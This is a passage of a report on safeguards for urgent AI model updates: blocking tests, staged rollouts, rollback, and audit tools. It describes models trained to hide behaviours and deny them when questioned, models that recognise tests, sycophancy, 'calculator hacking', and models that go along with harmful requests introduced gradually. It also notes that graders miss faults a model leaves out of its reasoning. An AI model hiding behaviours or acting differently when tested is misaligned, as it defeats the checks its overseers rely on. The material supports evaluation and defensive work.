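The developer should first confirm that the repair fixes the original fault, because otherwise there is no reason to take the risk of releasing it. This means running the old and new versions on the conversations that revealed the fault, and on new ones that raise the same problem in different words. The old version has to fail some of these, or the test isn't reproducing the fault. The new conversations are needed because a repair can work only on the reported cases, as Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones suggests.

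The update should next have to pass a fixed set of tests, with any failure blocking the release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact "frozen" suite that covers the product's main tasks and past failures and runs automatically whenever the model, prompts or underlying documents change. Chishti and colleagues add that each kind of risk needs its own pass mark, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. For an assistant that writes code, they suggest requiring more than 95% of database programs to pass their tests, all structured data to be in the right format, and no security violations.

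Small suites of this kind can find regressions. *Alteron* (2026) compared successive versions of a text classifier on a fixed test set and flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models and found that database and login code stayed stable while structured data often changed. Because they ran the prompts by hand, their result is more a demonstration than a measurement.

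Nobody has a good method for setting the pass marks. Chishti and colleagues chose theirs by intuition, and saw the same prompt pass in one run and fail in the next. Suppose the old version breaks a security rule in 0.5% of answers, and the gate requires no violations in 100 answers. An equally good new version would fail the gate 39% of the time, and staff would soon ignore the gate or rerun it until the version passed. The developer should run the old version through the suite several times in advance and set a pass mark that it meets reliably, except where even one failure would be unacceptable.

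Testers should then use the new version for a few hours and have the power to stop the release. OpenAI's testers in April 2025 were not told to look for sycophancy, so testers need a list of known risks as well as time to explore. They also need a rule for acting on their doubts. A sensible rule is to stop the release if a tester finds a specific problem that a colleague can reproduce, and to spend another hour on a targeted test if a tester has only a vague unease. This takes testers' instincts seriously without letting everyone who dislikes the new tone block the release.

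Someone with no stake in the release should sign it off, though there are reasons to doubt how much approval boards help. The FCA found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. Even a perfect board would have approved most changes, because only 3.8% of major changes caused an incident. The 2,600 incidents that followed major changes despite the extra scrutiny are more worrying than the approval rate. DORA's findings also suggest that distant committees add delay without much safety.

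One competent reviewer on call is probably better than a committee. The reviewer only needs to confirm that the team tested the exact version it will release, that nobody has lowered a pass mark since the emergency began, and that the estimates of harm are believable. The reviewer doesn't need to repeat the tests. Firefox's release managers typically approved an urgent patch in about half an hour.

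The update should be released in stages, with a rollout that stops automatically if problems appear. In the service with 100 million conversations a day, a first stage of 1% handles about 42,000 an hour. Suppose a monitor normally flags one conversation in 1,000, or 42 an hour, and the rollout stops if it flags 65 or more in an hour. A version no worse than the old one would trigger a stop in roughly one hour in 2,000. A version that doubled the rate would have about a 98% chance of triggering one in the first hour. The monitor could also track how users respond. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes having reasoning models study people's responses to an answer to find faults that nobody had listed.

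An automatic stop is useful only if the developer can restore the old version, so the developer should rehearse the rollback before the release. It can send a little traffic to the old version with current settings and data, time the switch and check the answers. Knight Capital would have learned from such a trial that its old code was no longer safe. Staff at the firms the FCA consulted also wanted rollback plans to cover what to tell customers and which other services customers could use in the meantime.

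The last part is an expiry date, by which the developer must finish the full evaluation. Missing it must have an automatic consequence, or the date will slip. The old version could return or, if that would bring back a dangerous fault, the new one could be limited to fewer features or users. Only the independent reviewer should be able to grant an extension.

### Eight hours to release

A developer that can't run every check should rank them by the expected loss each avoids per hour. For each check, this is

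(chance of the fault × chance of finding it × loss if released) / hours

Suppose a chatbot has been giving dangerous advice about medicines. The developer has retrained it and wants to release the fix within eight hours. One team runs the checks one after another. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Hours | Chance of fault | Chance of finding it | Loss if released | Loss avoided | Per hour |
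|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fault | 0.5 | 20% | 90% | 500 | 90 | 180 |
| Blocking tests | 1.5 | 5% | 80% | 2,000 | 80 | 53 |
| Rollback rehearsal | 0.5 | 2.5% | 80% | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Replay of recent conversations | 2 | 8% | 50% | 1,500 | 60 | 30 |
| Hands-on testing | 3 | 6% | 40% | 2,500 | 60 | 20 |
| Automated audit | 3 | 4% | 35% | 2,500 | 35 | 12 |
| Long agent tasks | 8 | 3% | 60% | 2,000 | 36 | 4.5 |
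| Outside red teaming | 72 | 3% | 70% | 5,000 | 105 | 1.5 |

For the rollback rehearsal, the "fault" is that the developer needs to roll back and can't. The top five checks avoid an expected loss of 310. They take seven and a half hours, which leaves half an hour for the sign-off. Spending all eight hours on long agent tasks instead would have avoided an expected loss of 36. Outside red teaming avoids more expected loss than any other single check, but it takes three days, so it belongs in the full evaluation.

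The ranking also shows when to stop testing. If the faulty model does 25 units of harm an hour, three hours of hands-on testing would allow 75 more units of harm and prevent 60, so the developer should release after the first four checks and the sign-off, about five hours in. If the developer can first contain the fault and cut the harm to 5 units an hour, all five checks are clearly worthwhile.

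It is safer to choose the list of checks before an emergency, and to contain the fault while they run, than to decide during the emergency where to stop. The best place to stop does depend on the emergency, but the people making these estimates are tired and want to release, and small changes in the numbers can remove a check. Where containment is impossible, as with the hospital model that ranks emergency patients, the developer could release the repair to a small group after the first two checks and finish the remaining checks before releasing it more widely.

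The checks also overlap. If the replay would already catch a quarter of the faults that testers find, hands-on testing is worth 15 an hour, still more than the automated audit. If the replay would catch half, hands-on testing is worth only 10 an hour, and the audit should go first. With enough staff and computers, the developer can do both at once.

A developer that changes the repair after a failed check has to rerun the earlier checks on the new version. If the quick checks come first, a bad repair usually fails early.

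### Faster ways to test

Replaying recent conversations gives the most direct evidence about ordinary use. At the speed assumed earlier, the developer could replay 200,000 of them in 100 minutes. Williams and colleagues also had an automated auditor search the replayed answers for faults that nobody had defined. In a retrospective test, it found GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking", the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was fairly common.

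Their replays left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. A developer facing an emergency in one of these areas would need other data. Many of the graders also relied on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss a fault that the model had learned to leave out of it.

Automated auditing tools can test models in situations that don't appear in recent conversations. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an auditor model plays the user and the software tools over many turns. A judge model then scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other problems. Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that it handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders would trust the results.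 According to Anthropic, a researcher can use Petri to test an idea about a model with "only minutes of hands-on effort", so it suits a tester who has a vague worry and one hour to pursue it.

Petri explores a wide range of behaviours, while a companion tool, Bloom, measures one behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom invents scenarios, plays them out and scores the answers. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to build tests for four behaviours, including a form of sycophancy, and ran them on 16 models. The design work took only a few days, much less time than such tests usually need.

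Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand to check the scores. The best judge model's scores correlated with their labels at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also instructed models to behave oddly in ten ways, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original in nine. In the tenth, self-promotion, the original promoted itself just as much. But changing the model that ran the conversations could change the scores substantially, so a developer comparing two versions should keep the rest of the setup the same.

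These tools still miss a lot. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Giving the investigator summaries of Petri's conversations lowered the overall rate to 30.9%.

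Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the fault. Ordinary questioning found the models' excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but their habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, the investigator found the deference in 41. Petri would therefore be well worth running on an update that might flatter people. If runs were independent, three runs that each had a 35.5% chance of finding a fault would find it at least once 73% of the time, but repeating the same audit helps much less with a behaviour it is bad at finding.

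The detection rate for accidental faults could be higher, because developers don't train their models to hide mistakes and because Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model as the investigator. It could also be lower, because their investigator knew there was something to find.

Unlike an ordinary auditor, a developer making an urgent update still has the old version to compare with the new one. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that sends the same prompts to two models and looks for systematic differences. For example, the agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when refusing to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when somebody mentioned self-harm. The agent seldom reported differences between identical models, and on subtle changes it almost always did better than an agent that saw only one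 model.

The agent failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume its user was female. It reported several real differences from the original, such as shorter answers, but never the intended one. A developer would have learned about the training's side effects but not its most important change. The method is still easy to run, and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that comparing two models' answers with an ordinary language model worked about as well as a method that examines their internal activity.

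### When the model knows it is a test

Audits are also less reliable when the model recognises them. Developers can make them more realistic, but only up to a point. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote its scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Among Claude models, the typical rate of showing awareness of being tested fell by 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some no longer noticed the opportunity. A better score after such a change may not be evidence of better character.

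In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the model under test criticise each of the auditor's moves so that the auditor could make them more lifelike. They then showed it one audit and one real conversation and asked which looked more real. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

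| Model | Ordinary audit | Improved audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the improved audits were easy to recognise, and they used about as much computing power as extending an ordinary audit from 30 turns to 235. The measure of how recognisable they are is fragile, as *Measuring eval awareness* notes. It probably also overstates the problem, because a model that can recognise an audit when asked may not be thinking about that possibility during one.

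The extra realism changed what the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but went along with some when they came up gradually during routine work, often after its own reasoning had noted the problem. But longer ordinary audits with the same computing power produced more bad behaviour overall. A developer with a few hours should probably use the ordinary audit to find as many faults as it can, and replayed conversations to judge how common those faults are, since GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish the replays from real use.

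### Which part would have caught each failure

The table applies the gate to the failures described earlier.

| Failure | Part most likely to catch it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Blocking test of one calculation by hand | Reviewers saw the error-prone spreadsheets and approved them |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Automatic stop | Knight had a position limit but had not connected it |
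| McAfee, 2010 | Blocking test on an ordinary Windows computer | McAfee had just changed its testing process |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Staged rollout | CrowdStrike did not stage detection files |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Hands-on testers with power to stop | They did not name the flattery |
| Grok, July 2025 | Blocking tests with extremist posts | xAI would have had to run them after a change to software |
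| Waymo, school buses | Regression test with a stopped bus | The car also had to calculate that it was in the way |
| Waymo, construction zones | Repair tested on new examples | Closures vary a great deal |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Staged rollout with automatic stop | Some customers got wrong scores, not error pages |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Staged rollout with automatic stop | Engineers thought the switch was harmless |
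| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Automatic stop | The program's job was to delete addresses |

Such a table is easy to fill in once the cause is known. The need to test CrowdStrike's 21st field is obvious now, but none of the 12 tests CrowdStrike wrote did so. The rows that rely on staging or an automatic stop deserve the most trust, because those measures work without anyone guessing the fault in advance. The rows for Grok and the school buses deserve less, because they depend on somebody having written the right test.

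Most of these releases were not emergencies. Checks required only for urgent updates would not have covered the GPT-4o update or CrowdStrike's file, so the same minimum has to apply to routine releases and to changes in settings.

The table also leaves out the good fixes that a gate would delay. The FCA counted over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, and about 1.5% of them, or roughly 500, caused a new incident. An eight-hour gate would have delayed the changes by 264,000 hours in total. If it had prevented 60% of those incidents, that would be nearly 900 hours of delay for each one prevented, which is too much for minor repairs to a bank's payment screen. An eight-hour gate suits a retrained chatbot with millions of users, but a gate for a configuration file should take minutes.

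### Keeping the short route short

If the minimum checks take a day and the full evaluation takes a month, staff will be tempted to call every release urgent. The FCA's figures suggest that this may already happen with ordinary software. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. Old systems that break more often may explain part of the difference, since the regulator found a link between old systems and emergency changes.

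The expiry date makes the short route much less tempting, because the developer still has to do the full evaluation. The developer could also bar a team with an overdue evaluation from using the short route again, except to repair a fault that is harming people. Managers should count how often each team uses the route and investigate a rising share. A strict quota would be a mistake, because it might block an urgent fix in the worst emergency of the year.

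DORA recommends making the normal release process faster, so that teams would have less reason to bypass it. This works well for automated tests but badly for laboratory studies, which take longer than an afternoon however they are organised.

### When developers train to the tests

A fixed set of tests gets less informative with use. Anthropic warns that evaluations can leak into new models' training data or become too easy as models improve. A team repairing a model in a hurry may also train it on the same examples used to check the repair.

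The developer should therefore hide some of the tests from the people who train the model, and write new ones for each release. Bloom can help because it generates different scenarios from the same description each time. Suppose the old version fails 6% of both the reused and the new tests, and the repaired version fails 1% of the reused tests but still 6% of the new ones. The repair has probably taught the model little beyond the reused tests. Those tests are still useful for comparing versions, because when two versions are tested on different scenarios, a difference in their failure rates can come from the scenarios rather than the models.

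### Updates that should never use the gate

The minimum checks are not enough for an update that may add dangerous abilities. They leave out the slow studies of whether a model helps people make weapons, and staged rollout and rollback can't undo a serious attack. A new base model, training meant to improve hacking or biology skills, powerful new tools and the release of downloadable weights should wait for the full evaluation. Waiting seldom prolongs an existing harm, because fixing a fault rarely requires a more capable model.

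The hardest exception would be an attack in progress that defenders could stop only with a stronger model. The developer could then test that model for the most serious dangers and give it to a few vetted defenders under close supervision, without releasing it to everyone.

A repair can also make the model more dangerous by accident. The blocking tests should include a short check of dangerous skills, and if those skills have clearly increased, the update should go through full evaluation. The tests should also measure refusals with the external filters switched off, because a check of skills alone would have missed the regression that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

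Developers sometimes combine an urgent repair with improvements that add new abilities. They should release the repair after the minimum checks and hold back the improvements. If the repair exists only as part of a more capable model, the developer can contain the fault by adding a filter or switching off a feature until the full evaluation is done.
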